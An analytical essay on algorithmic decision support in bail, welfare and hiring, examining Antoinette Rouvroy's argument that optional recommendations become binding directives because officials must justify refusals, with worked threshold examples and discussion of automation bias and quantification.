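# When optional algorithmic recommendations work as directives for the people meant to supervise them

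## Predictions, recommendations and decisions

Algorithmic decision support is software that advises a person who keeps the formal power to decide. Judges see a risk score before they set bail, child welfare workers see one before they open an investigation, and recruiters see a "fit" score next to an applicant's name. Some of this software uses machine learning, and some adds up points from a checklist.

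Public bodies usually leave the final decision in high-stakes matters to a person, and many laws push them to do so. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 such laws, guidelines and manuals. Twenty of them restrict decisions made by a machine alone, fourteen stress the official's freedom to disagree with the machine, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects that they all assume, without testing it, that people can oversee an algorithm effectively. In 2016 the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy had raised a different doubt, that advice an official may lawfully refuse can still bind if refusing it takes arguments as quantifiable as the algorithm's own. Judging that claim requires distinguishing between some of the things that the word "algorithm" covers.

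### From a score to a decision

A prediction is an algorithm's estimate of how likely an outcome is, often shown as a score or a risk level. A recommendation is a proposed action. Somebody has to supply a rule, usually a threshold, that turns predictions into recommendations. The official then makes the decision, which may differ from the recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a study of bail in Kentucky that separates the effect of recommendations from that of predictions, calls a recommendation "the result of a normative mapping from predictions to actions". "Normative" here means that the mapping expresses somebody's view of what ought to happen.

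Suppose a welfare office has ten claims to process. An algorithm estimates the chance that each claim is wrong, and the office can either pay at once or hold the money while someone checks. One manager would hold every claim above 20% and another every claim above 50%, so the same estimates could lead to different decisions.

| Claim | Estimated chance that the claim is wrong | Recommendation at a 20% threshold | Recommendation at a 50% threshold |
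|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | Pay | Pay |
| B | 7% | Pay | Pay |
| C | 11% | Pay | Pay |
| D | 15% | Pay | Pay |
| E | 22% | Hold | Pay |
| F | 28% | Hold | Pay |
| G | 36% | Hold | Pay |
| H | 45% | Hold | Pay |
| I | 61% | Hold | Hold |
| J | 80% | Hold | Hold |

The predictions are identical in both columns, yet four of the ten claimants get a different recommendation. If the estimates are sound, about three of the ten claims are wrong. On average, the 20% threshold would stop 2.7 wrong claims and delay 3.3 rightful claimants, while the 50% threshold would stop 1.4 wrong claims and delay 0.6 rightful claimants. Which threshold is better depends on how bad it is to keep someone waiting for rent money compared with paying out money in error, and more data will not settle that question.

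There is a standard formula for this trade-off, which McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, use as the baseline for a model of assisted decisions. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is wrong. Paying carries an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a wrong payment, and holding carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a needless delay. The two are equal at the threshold

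$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of a needless delay}}{\text{cost of a needless delay} + \text{cost of a wrong payment}}$$

An office that sets the threshold at 50% therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad, and one that sets it at 20% treats a wrong payment as four times as bad as a needless delay. Any threshold implies such a ratio, even if the office never writes it down. The formula also gives every claimant's delay the same weight, although a delay does more harm to a claimant who faces eviction next week. An official who knows about the eviction may have good reason to depart from the recommendation even when the prediction is sound.

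American courts do something similar openly. Many use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores a defendant on two scales, one for failing to appear in court and one for new criminal activity. The scores are not recommendations in themselves, as APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, written for courts that adopt the tool, points out. A local team that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police fills in a grid that matches each pair of scores to a level of supervision after release. The guide asks the team to consider the county's staff and services, so two counties could properly recommend different levels of supervision for the same defendant. It also lets the team add policies unrelated to the prediction. For example, someone with no criminal record who is charged with first-degree violence will score very low, but many counties choose to recommend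 closer supervision anyway. Where researchers developed and validated the tool, a score of 1 on each scale went with a success rate of roughly 90%, but a new county has to fill in its first grid before it knows its own rate.

In Kentucky the legislature chose the cut-off, recommending release without money bail for any defendant who scored below 14 on a 24-point scale. Albright observes that a cut-off of 2 on the same scores would have pushed judges towards harsher bail than they were already setting.

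Predictions and recommendations are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a doctor who sees a high risk score may read it as advice to order a test. Labels also turn predictions into recommendations, though less obviously, because someone has to choose a cut-off before calling a case "high risk" or colouring it red.

### Four ways to combine a person and an algorithm

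Albright sorts decision systems by how much they lean on the algorithm:

1. **No algorithm.** The official decides from the file and the hearing.
2. **Prediction only.** The official also sees a score or a risk level, with no advice on what to do about it.
3. **Prediction with recommendation.** The official sees the score and a proposed action, and may depart from it.
4. **Algorithm decides.** A rule turns the output into the outcome, and no official chooses.

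Lending is an everyday case of prediction with recommendation, according to the account of Albright's work in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). An algorithm predicts how likely an applicant is to default, the firm may recommend refusal above a certain risk, and an employee often makes the final decision. The algorithm used for British school grades in 2020 came close to determining the outcome. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used it to standardise results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

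The four settings also help in interpreting research. Studies that find algorithms outperform people tend to compare decisions made without an algorithm to decisions made by one, but few agencies face that choice. Most move from no algorithm to one of the two settings in between. Because they usually introduce the score and the advice together, a before-and-after comparison cannot show which one changed people's decisions.

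Rouvroy's argument is about cases where a prediction comes with a recommendation that works in practice as a decision. An official signs and the file records a human decision, but the outcome is the same as if the algorithm's threshold had been applied automatically.

### Discretion and its imitation

Discretion is an official's authority to choose among lawful outcomes in a particular case. People were debating how much of it officials should have long before software existed. Green draws his account of this debate from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who wrote about "street-level bureaucrats": the judges, police officers, teachers and social workers who apply public policy to individuals. They have to follow rules so that everyone is treated alike, but they also have to respond to the person in front of them, and these two aims conflict.

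An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation. In the welfare office, if an official pays claim F immediately, she overrides the advice under the 20% threshold but follows it under the 50% threshold, even though the claimant and her reasons are the same. Whether she counts as independent or compliant therefore depends on the threshold her manager set, and an agency's published override rate partly depends on it too.

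Officials can have discretion and not use it. Supervision is nominal when a person formally decides but seldom examines or changes the output. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes a typical case in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its findings on recruitment software. A tool marks job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review every score, but he starts with the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though he clicked the button each time. The same manager may weigh a green candidate's answers with care, so his supervision can be genuine for some applicants and nominal for others. An employer therefore cannot prove much by pointing to the files he did read.

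In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, borrows the word "quasi-automation" for human decisions of this kind. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is running on its own.

A justification asymmetry is a rule or practice that requires reasons for refusing a recommendation but not for accepting it. Kentucky's judges worked under a mild one. To override a recommendation, a judge had to give the pretrial officer a reason over the phone, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. An agency that required a signed memorandum with supporting figures would impose a much heavier burden, and Rouvroy is thinking of something closer to that.

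### What a high acceptance rate can mean

Suppose that an official in the welfare office accepts all ten recommendations at the 20% threshold. This doesn't show that the algorithm is in charge, because at least three very different kinds of official would have the same record.

One of them read every file, formed her own view and agreed. Her agreement is not very surprising, because most cases in most offices are probably not close. Few people would object to paying claim A or checking claim J. An overall acceptance rate mostly measures these easy cases, while any dispute about who is deciding concerns claims like E to H, where sensible people could disagree. An office could report 90% acceptance whether its officials think hard about every borderline file or never think about any.

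Another official may not have looked. The cause is sometimes workload, as with a recruiter who has hundreds of applications to get through, and sometimes automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available information contradicts it. Green distinguishes two kinds of resulting mistake. In an error of omission, the official fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when she pays claim A despite a forged payslip in the file. In an error of commission, she follows advice that the evidence in front of her contradicts, as when she holds claim F although a letter from the employer has already cleared the matter up.

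The effect can be large, even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and twelve of the remaining forty wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, which shows that long experience weakens the effect but does not remove it. Because the product was a sham and the researchers chose its error rate, these figures are weak evidence of how often doctors go wrong in an ordinary clinic.

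The last official reviewed the case, disagreed with the recommendation and signed anyway. The EDPS observes that operators may decline to override a recommendation because they fear the consequences, particularly if it later turns out to have been right. McLaughlin and Spiess mention audits and public backlash as possible consequences of going against the advice. This problem differs from automation bias, although an acceptance rate cannot distinguish the two. Training on over-trusting machines would not help this official, because she already trusts her own judgment but has decided that it isn't safe to act on it.

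People who study or regulate these systems fairly often treat the fact that users follow recommendations as evidence of automation bias. The EDPS, for example, presents the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham police used to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending, as a classic case because officers frequently followed it. It may have been one, but officers who had read the file and agreed with the tool would also have followed it frequently.

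Experimenters often ask for a person's own answer first, so that they can see whether the advice changes it. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, had 46 people judge whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, then showed them an AI's suggestion and let them revise. Two situations are informative. If the person was right and the AI wrong, switching to the AI's answer is over-reliance. If the person was wrong and the AI right, keeping the first answer is a mistake of self-reliance. Von Felten and colleagues say that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer already matches the advice, since the person may have been following their own judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, criticises two common statistics, the share of advice that people agree with and the share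 of answers that they change after seeing it, because neither takes account of whether the advice was correct.

Few offices record what an official thought before seeing the recommendation. Even if one did, an official might switch towards the advice out of persuasion, laziness or fear, and telling these apart would require knowing which documents the official opened and what happened to the last colleague who refused. The correct answer is often unknown as well. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expect automation bias to be hard to prove in any particular system because, for many decisions, it is difficult and perhaps impossible to say what an unbiased official would have decided. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) suggests that organisations track both how often staff override recommendations and how many errors they detect. The error count is more informative,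 but it requires someone to know where the errors are. The override rate is 100% minus the acceptance rate, so it shares that rate's weakness.

Because the acceptance rate is so open to interpretation, people who look at similar offices disagree about who is deciding in them. Rouvroy holds that optional recommendations become directives because officials have to justify refusing them. Others think officials should have to justify departing from a recommendation, since unexplained discretion lets in bias and arbitrary treatment. Several researchers who have watched officials at work report that the officials mostly keep their discretion, and ignore, overrule or work around the tools their managers give them.

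## Rouvroy's argument that optional advice becomes a directive

Rouvroy (2016) makes this argument in about a page of *Of Data and Men*, a report advising a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, on how to revise the Council's data protection treaty, Convention 108, for very large data sets. The views are her own, not the Council's official position. Under the draft treaty, nobody should face a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views considered, and anyone could ask for the reasoning behind processing whose results an organisation had applied to them. Rouvroy thought neither right went far enough, partly because a system that only makes recommendations can have much the same effect as one that decides.

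### What gives advice its force

Rouvroy uses "prescriptive force" to mean the degree to which an automated output compels, persuades or gives people an incentive to act on it. This force depends on four groups of factors.

The room a system leaves for human judgment depends most obviously on its purpose. Software that supplies information leaves more room than software that recommends, and software that replaces the human decision leaves none. The way the system is physically set up also matters, because it determines whether anyone can ignore the output without bringing things to a halt. Rouvroy imagines a car that will not start until every passenger has fastened a seatbelt. She also imagines an airport where software that detects suspicious behaviour alerts the guards, stops the lifts and escalators, and locks the doors to the public areas. Guards who think the alarm is false still have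 to act, because ignoring it would amount to closing the airport.

The other factors lie outside the software. Some concern how work is organised, including how managers measure productivity. The rest are psychological and concern how much the worker fears risk, how readily she takes individual responsibility, and whether she tends to obey or resist when managers tell her to speed up.

Identical software could therefore be advisory in one office and binding in another. Rouvroy had made this point a year earlier in *L'algorithme n'est « pas un système de prédiction mais d’intervention »* (Hourdeaux, 2015), an interview with the French news site Mediapart. Her example was an official who takes an enormous personal risk by freeing a prisoner against an algorithm's advice. She attributed the algorithm's force to social, legal and hierarchical conditions, not to the technology. If so, the force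 of a recommendation should vary a good deal from place to place, and an institution could change it without changing the code.

### The argument in steps

Rouvroy expects officials to ignore recommendations in some rare cases and, probably in most, to copy them almost automatically into their own decisions. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows, with the last step left implicit in her text:

1. An official who refuses a recommendation is likely to get less work done.
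2. She also becomes personally responsible for the decision and its consequences, and has to justify it if it turns out badly.
3. Had she followed the recommendation, she could have shifted the blame onto the computer system.
4. The existence of a recommendation therefore creates a duty to justify refusing it.
5. An appeal to conscience, or to what seems fair in the circumstances, does not meet that duty. The official needs arguments "at least as quantifiable as algorithmic predictions".
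6. An official who has no such arguments will find it hard to refuse, so advice that she may lawfully reject works as a directive.

Rouvroy reports no data for any of this. The claim about productivity is empirical, and it is plausible. Suppose a welfare official needs two minutes to accept a recommendation and twenty to refuse one with reasons. In the extra time each refusal takes, she could have accepted the recommendations in nine other files. Whether this bothers her depends on whether anybody counts the files, and an office could remove most of the pressure by giving staff credit for the extra time.

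The claims about blame are empirical as well. In a 2014 talk, later published in *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), Rouvroy illustrated them with early release from prison, where a judge who departs from the recommendation takes personal responsibility for a possible second offence. In her 2016 report, she argues in a different context that once people act on a prediction, nobody can establish what would have happened otherwise. This strengthens the point about blame, because the mistake never comes to light if a judge follows the advice and keeps a harmless prisoner inside, whereas everyone can see it if she frees a prisoner against the advice and he reoffends.

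This suggests that judges face more pressure to follow advice to detain than advice to release, because a judge who detains someone against advice to release him runs little risk of a visible failure. Rouvroy's argument does not distinguish between the two cases.

### From blame to a duty to give reasons

Rouvroy's inference from blame to a duty is weaker than it looks, because having to explain a refusal that went wrong is different from having to explain every refusal. Presumably most refusals never go wrong in a way that anyone notices. She also introduces the pressures on officials as "conceivable" in "quite a number of cases", but then derives the duty from "the very existence" of a recommendation, which would cover every case. She doesn't specify whether she means a duty imposed by statute, one imposed by a manager, or one that an official simply feels.

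The argument differs slightly in the French version of the report, which the Council of Europe also published. Where the English has "consequently", the French has *aussi*, "also", which makes the duty a further effect of the recommendation rather than a result of the points about productivity and blame. On this reading, Rouvroy's conclusion could hold even if officials lost neither time nor reputation by refusing, but the duty would need separate support, which she does not give. In the French, officials justify themselves "not so much" by conscience as by quantifiable arguments, whereas the English rules conscience out.

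### Why the reasons would have to be quantifiable

Rouvroy's claim that officials need quantifiable arguments to reject a numerical recommendation is the most distinctive step in her argument and the least supported. It is much less familiar, and much less obvious, than the idea that officials avoid blame. She cites nobody for it, and it fits poorly with Kentucky, where "flight risk" was a sufficient reason for an override.

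Rouvroy comes closest to a defence a little later in the report, where she predicts that an affected person's account will carry little weight beside findings that everyone expects to be objective. The same may well be true of an official's account. Someone who reviews a file after a bad outcome will find a percentage and a sentence about the claimant's character, and could see the percentage as the more serious reason even if no rule gives it priority. An experiment could test whether reviewers react this way.

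It is also unclear how strictly to read "quantifiable". In the welfare office, claim F has a 28% chance of being wrong, which is above the 20% threshold at which the office would hold it. A letter from the claimant's employer contains no statistics, but it is relevant to whether the claim is wrong. The official can use it to argue that 28% is too high for this claimant, and a reviewer could check the letter. Such reasons would probably be acceptable even under a fairly strict requirement for figures.

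A reason that leaves the prediction alone is in more trouble. Suppose that there is no letter. The official accepts the 28% but wants to pay because the claimant faces eviction next week. The 20% threshold puts the cost of a needless delay at a quarter of the cost of a wrong payment. For payment to be the better choice at 28%, that ratio would have to exceed

$$\frac{0.28}{1 - 0.28} \approx 0.39$$

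The official would therefore have to show that a delay is about 1.6 times as bad for this claimant as the office assumes for everybody (0.39 divided by 0.25). It is hard to see where she would get that number, but the manager who chose the 20% threshold had no better source for his ratio. She has to produce a calculation to disagree, while nobody asks him for one because his judgment is built into the recommendation.

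This is probably the strongest case for Rouvroy's step from optional advice to directive, though it supports a narrower claim than hers. A demand for figures would silence officials who dispute how the office has weighed one harm against another, but those who dispute the facts can often find evidence that a reviewer would accept.

### Three losses

Rouvroy infers that three things disappear when officials have to justify themselves in this way. The first is undecidability, an idea from the philosopher Jacques Derrida that calculation cannot settle some cases and someone must decide them anyway. Judges must rule even though they know that calculation alone will never achieve justice. The "radical" uncertainty Rouvroy describes remains after a probability has been estimated, for example when a judge doubts whether a generally sensible rule ought to apply to the person in front of her. A 45%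 chance that claim H is wrong is a different kind of uncertainty, because any threshold will resolve it.

Officials would also lose the chance to depart from the "optimum" decision out of clemency, generosity or solidarity. Rouvroy calls these impulses incalculable and unforeseeable, and holds that quantitative arguments alone can never justify them. In the 2014 talk she had said that nobody can digitise misery or pity, and that this is the difference between a robot judge and a human one.

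Finally, officials may lose the ability to assess cases themselves because they no longer practise it. Rouvroy calls this loss of skill "proletarisation", a term she takes from the philosopher Bernard Stiegler. She worries that if the system breaks down, people who have come to depend on it will be unable to make any decisions.

These losses do not all rest on the same premises. The threat to undecidability and clemency depends on officials having to give quantifiable reasons, so most of it disappears if their superiors will accept a sentence about hardship. Officials could lose their skills wherever they accept most recommendations without much thought, whatever the reason and whatever the rules on overrides. Only observation could show whether officials with an algorithm are less merciful than officials without one, even if it is true by definition that figures cannot justify an incalculable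 impulse.

Rouvroy's argument also depends partly on how she defines "decision". For her, a true decision requires that no particular solution be necessary, and the alternative is obedience or conformism. She told Hourdeaux that deciding means settling a matter in uncertainty, not following a recommendation. Taken literally, this would mean that even an official who reads every file and happens to agree with the recommendation each time is not deciding, which seems wrong. A more plausible test is whether the official could have refused. The answer depends on how much time, blame and paperwork a refusal would have involved, so the definition alone cannot show that officials who follow advice have stopped deciding.

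### Why correcting errors would not be enough

Someone might accept all this and still regard it as progress, since algorithms are fast and may avoid their users' prejudices. Rouvroy expects such a person to worry only that the machine might make mistakes, because the data could be false or incomplete or the model unsuitable. The remedy would then be to find and correct the errors.

She objects to three assumptions behind this diagnosis, namely that the facts contain an objective truth which the algorithm would have found if nothing had gone wrong, that people can detect and repair its errors, and that a just decision simply translates the facts into action. In her counterexample, which concerns hiring, employers in a region supply their personnel records, and an algorithm uses them to build "employability" profiles. Women and members of a certain ethnic group appear more often in the records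 among employees who left the workforce early or were never promoted. Human resources managers then receive the message that people in these groups are statistically less successful at work. Discrimination may have produced the pattern, but it does not appear in the data as discrimination, partly because many victims never go to court.

A search for errors could miss the problem. Suppose a firm has 100 men and 100 women who are equally good at their jobs, and its managers promoted 30 of the men and 20 of the women. A model that knew only each person's sex would predict a 30% chance of promotion for men and 20% for women. If the managers carried on as before, both predictions would be accurate. An employer who shortlisted everyone above 25% would interview all the men and none of the women, even though every record in the database was correct.

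Rouvroy concludes that such a profile has a mechanical objectivity, which comes from automating the analysis and keeping human viewpoints out. A critical objectivity would ask how the facts came about and whether they could have been different. She quotes the philosopher Georges Canguilhem on the circumstances behind facts: "Whoever knows the circumstances will change them." She also does not put most of the blame on the manager who follows the recommendation, since he may have turned to the software to cancel out his own prejudices.

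The example also makes the demand for quantifiable reasons look more worrying. A manager who suspects that the profile reflects old prejudice has a good reason to ignore the profile, but the prejudice doesn't show in the records she would use to prove it.

Still, Rouvroy overstates her case when she writes that the cause will be "completely hidden". Anyone who compares promotion rates by sex will see the gap, and an auditor can ask whether promotion is a fair measure of ability. One could also call choosing a bad measure an error. The diagnosis of machine error would then be incomplete mainly because people apply it too narrowly. Her deeper point holds, however. An audit can establish what a profile measures and whom it disadvantages, but someone must still judge whether acting on the profile is just, and Rouvroy wants people to be able to challenge that judgment whether or not an algorithm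 contributed to it.

### Giving reasons instead of disclosing the logic

Rouvroy thinks the draft treaty's right to have one's views considered would not achieve this, because a person's views would carry little weight against the algorithm's findings. People also have almost no influence over their own profiles, since the model is built from other people's data before it is applied to them. Her main remedy is to require reasons for any decision that significantly affects someone and relies on automated processing. Those reasons would have to address the person's own circumstances and could not rest on the profile alone. She proposed rewriting Article 8(c) of the draft so that people could obtain them on request.

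The proposal fits Rouvroy's diagnosis fairly well. If officials must also give reasons for accepting a recommendation, the justification asymmetry shrinks, though it may not disappear. Under Rouvroy's wording, the affected person has to ask for those reasons, whereas the pressure on an official who refuses a recommendation can also come from the official's managers. A welfare office could answer every claimant who wrote in and still require a memorandum with figures from any employee who overrode the software.

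Rouvroy's new wording would have replaced a right to know the reasoning behind the processing, which she considers unrealistic. Algorithms that learn from data find correlations without starting from a theory or hypothesis, so there may be no reasoning to explain in a way people could follow. She also calls the demand paradoxical, quoting the scholar David Golumbia, who says it amounts to asking to see something that is by nature invisible to human beings. Even if an organisation could explain the logic, the explanation would leave out where the data came from, which instruments recorded them and how they were cleaned.

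This objection covers fewer systems than her argument about officials does. A judge may find it as hard to depart from a simple checklist as from a model nobody understands. But disclosure is realistic for checklists, since a court can take a defendant through Kentucky's 24-point scale line by line. It would still not tell the defendant why the judge followed the score in his case, which is what Rouvroy thinks he most needs to know.

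Her other remedy concerns indirect discrimination, where a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. An applicant who suspects it will struggle to prove it when the system is opaque and a trade secret. Rouvroy would therefore reverse the burden of proof, so that those who use automatic systems to make decisions must show that the results do not discriminate. She told Hourdeaux that objectivity is very hard to prove, and that companies would in practice have to justify turning people down, which would bring back human responsibility. She wanted to add to Article 8bis of the treaty a requirement that organisations demonstrate the absence of discrimination to the supervisory authority. She acknowledged that this faced a legal obstacle, because it was uncertain how far the ban on discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights applied between private parties,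 such as an applicant and a firm.

The reversed burden of proof is slightly at odds with the rest of Rouvroy's argument. An employer would most naturally meet it with statistics on how different groups fare, and its managers might then become warier of departing from recommendations in ways that worsen the figures. The reversal also relies on people being able to detect discriminatory effects, and her employability example made that seem almost impossible.

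The Council took up some of these ideas but left the treaty's wording largely as it was. The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the protection of individuals* (2017) recommend that organisations using big data demonstrate the absence of discrimination where there are signs of it, and that decisions take account of all the circumstances. The guidelines keep the disclosure of reasoning that Rouvroy had called unrealistic. They also say that a human decision-maker should be free not to rely on a recommendation "on the basis of reasonable arguments". Under this clause, a decision-maker still needs arguments to reject a recommendation but not to follow one, though those arguments need not contain any figures. The revised treaty, the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018), contains neither of Rouvroy's two proposed wordings. It retains the right to know the reasoning underlying the processing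 and gives organisations only a general duty to demonstrate that they comply.

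## The wider critique of governing by data

Shorter queues and better screens might help officials who follow recommendations because they are tired or trust computers too much, but Rouvroy thinks the problem is also political. In the preface to her 2016 report, she writes that big data lets a society subcontract to automatic systems the job of defining merit, need and desirability, the categories that govern who gets what. Otherwise politicians would have to set those categories, or people would have to agree on them. On this view, an official who rejects a recommendation in one case is also rejecting a definition of need that no legislature voted on.

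### From traces to profiles

Rouvroy developed this idea with the philosopher Thomas Berns. Their term "algorithmic governmentality" means governing people through statistical profiles instead of law, politics and shared norms. In *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, Rouvroy and Berns (2013) divide it into three stages, which they say merge in practice.

First, organisations collect and store data by default, often before anybody knows what it will be for. They record a purchase or a journey without the circumstances in which it happened. People give up this data easily because each record seems trivial. The records also look objective, because it is hard to see why anyone would have slanted something so trivial.

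Software then searches the data for correlations. Because nobody has to supply a hypothesis first, the result can look like a fact no one thought up. Rouvroy and Berns worry that people will forget to ask whether a correlation reflects a cause, though they do not object to correlations in themselves. They think politics consists partly in refusing to act on correlations alone.

Finally, an organisation matches a person to a profile and acts on it, for instance by refusing her a loan. She can rarely see the profile.

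Suppose the welfare office's software scores claim F at 28% because it has found that claims filed after midnight by people who have just moved house are unusually likely to be wrong. No legislator decided that moving house should count against a claimant, and nobody at the office has had to defend the idea. But an official who pays claim F anyway has visibly taken a position. The justification asymmetry therefore has a source outside her psychology. Somebody chose the data and the threshold, but the rule behind the recommendation seems to have no author, so there is nobody to ask for reasons.

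In insurance, a prediction can settle a political question without anybody raising it. Suppose 100 people insure against a loss of €10,000. Ten have a 30% chance of suffering it and the other ninety have a 2% chance. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it must charge each person €480 to cover the expected losses. With accurate profiles, it could charge the ten €3,000 each and the ninety €200 each. It would collect €48,000 either way, but the people at low risk would no longer subsidise those at high risk. Rouvroy and Berns argue that such exact pricing destroys the idea of insurance. Rouvroy told Hourdeaux that if life insurers could use internet data, premiums would rise sharply for people who are ill and for women whose partners beat them. Whether these people should pay more is a question about solidarity, and improving the model would not resolve it.

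### Acting before anyone can disobey

The word "governmentality" comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how people shape what others do, including by changing what those others are able to do. He distinguished several forms of power. Law forbids certain acts, and discipline trains people until they hold themselves to a norm. A third form, which he called security, changes people's surroundings so that unwanted events become rarer without anyone having to forbid them. To reduce benefit fraud, a law would punish false claims, discipline would teach claimants to report every change in their income, and security would redesign the payment process.

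Rouvroy and Berns place algorithmic governmentality closest to security, but they think it also breaks with what Foucault described. Its distinctive method is pre-emption, which Rouvroy (2016), in *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde*, defines as making something merely possible either certain or impossible. A welfare office would pre-empt fraud if it refused to pay anyone whose profile resembled those of past fraudsters. A claimant it turned away would have no chance to commit the fraud and no way to show that she had never intended to. Rouvroy concludes that pre-emption makes disobedience, judgment and punishment unnecessary and norms impossible to detect or dispute.

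Rouvroy (2013), in *The end(s) of critique*, explains what is lost by drawing on the English jurist Jeremy Bentham, who thought that a law needed two parts, one telling people what to do and another telling a judge to punish those who disobey. Neither part makes it impossible to break the law. Someone who breaks it can explain herself in court, and her case may persuade others that the law is wrong. Rouvroy therefore defends some features of the legal process that people usually regard as defects, such as its slowness and inefficiency, because they give people time to contest a norm.

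She also contrasts law, which appeals to understanding and will, with alerts that trigger reflexes. Rouvroy and Berns imagine a traveller who finds a €180 flight to Pisa, looks for something cheaper elsewhere, and returns half an hour later to find the fare at €230. The airline has profiled her as someone who needs the ticket, and the rise hurries her into buying it. A red flag beside a claimant's name might similarly hurry an official.

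On the whole, though, pre-emption describes the position of defendants and claimants better than that of officials. A judge can still disobey a recommendation to detain someone, and the blame she risks is a sanction that pre-emption would make unnecessary. The exception is a system like Rouvroy's imaginary airport, where the doors lock before a guard can assess the alarm. Even if an ordinary recommendation pre-empts the defendant or claimant, it governs the official in an older way, through her fear of having to answer for refusing it.

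### Why a number can outrank a reason

None of this explains why the official's judgment should count for less than a figure when she does have to answer for a decision. The historian Theodore Porter probably has the best explanation, and it doesn't depend on anyone being in awe of numbers. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter 1996) argues that people insist on impersonal rules when they distrust those who decide. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance" because it can persuade people who don't know the decision-maker and have no reason to take her word.

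One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. Its calculations were loose at first, and the congressmen who oversaw it asked few questions because they wanted projects for their own districts. A 1936 law then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs. Utility companies resented competition from public dams, and railways resented canals, so both sent people to the hearings to attack the Corps's figures. They made the engineers explain their sampling methods, interest rate assumptions and freight forecasts. The companies won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

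Rivalry between agencies caused even more trouble. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build the same dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice of agency depended on the balance between flood control and irrigation benefits, but the two agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Uniform methods came to seem like the only way to avoid another such fight.

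In *Trust in Numbers*, an essay written 25 years after his book of the same name, Porter stresses that the engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis reluctantly. They answered their critics by claiming that it was all a matter of calculation, and their opponents could then hold them to that standard. Porter sees this as a story more about distrust than trust.

American accountants had a similar experience in the 1920s and 1930s, when some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgment. Regulators wanted standard categories, and the accountants largely lost. Porter sees their dependence on rules as a sign of weakness, since members of an elite profession are allowed to use discretion in matters of public interest. High-energy physicists, by contrast, rely on a detailed sense of one another's reliability, and formal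 objectivity is secondary among them, according to *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology.

Porter's history provides some of the support Rouvroy lacked for her claim about quantifiable reasons. An official who may have to defend herself to suspicious strangers has good reason to want a number to cite, whatever she thinks of its accuracy. The same history may also explain why "flight risk" was enough in Kentucky, since judges have high status and a pretrial officer on the phone is not a very hostile audience. A junior welfare official who expects an audit is in a position more like the Corps's.

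Numbers also affect which reasons an official can give. Sociologists call comparing different things on a common scale "commensuration". An official does this when she expresses the harm of an eviction as a multiple of the harm of an ordinary delay. Her manager can then weigh the eviction against a wrong payment without knowing anything else about the claimant. If she thinks the eviction does not belong on that scale, she cannot say so in the form her manager requires.

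*A Sociology of Quantification* (Espeland and Stevens, 2008) identifies five dimensions of quantification: the work it requires, reactivity, normative power, authority and aesthetic appeal. Reactivity means that people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it, so an agency that published each official's override rate might reduce overrides without telling anyone to follow the software. An agency pays analysts to do the work of producing its predictions, but an official who needs a figure for the harm of an eviction must do that work herself between appointments.

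In a 2010 passage that Rouvroy quotes, the jurist Alain Supiot, who later wrote *Governance by Numbers*, warned of a "speculative loop" in which people come to believe in figures and lose touch with what the figures were supposed to represent. A welfare office would be in this loop if its reviewers checked decisions against scores without anyone checking whether the scores reflected claimants' circumstances. An official could then describe a claimant's circumstances accurately and still fail the review.

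### How far the critique reaches

Rouvroy does not condemn all quantification. In her 2013 chapter, she separates data mining from benchmarking, in which people ideally negotiate what to measure and how. She thinks benchmarking fits well with due process because it binds people to a common language in which they can compare their merits and needs.

This distinction excludes more than she acknowledges. A local team fills in the grid for the Public Safety Assessment, and Kentucky's legislature chose its own cut-off, so a critic can find out who made these rules and ask them why. Rouvroy (2017), in *La vie n'est pas donnée*, defines algorithmic governmentality as government based on the processing of massive data "rather than" on politics, law and social norms, but Kentucky's system came from politics and law. Her example from politics is also doubtful. She criticises Emmanuel Macron's presidential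 campaign for processing 25,000 individual answers to a doorstep questionnaire, as though a programme could follow from opinions that nobody had debated. But voters could still reject the programme, so the data replaced at most one part of politics.

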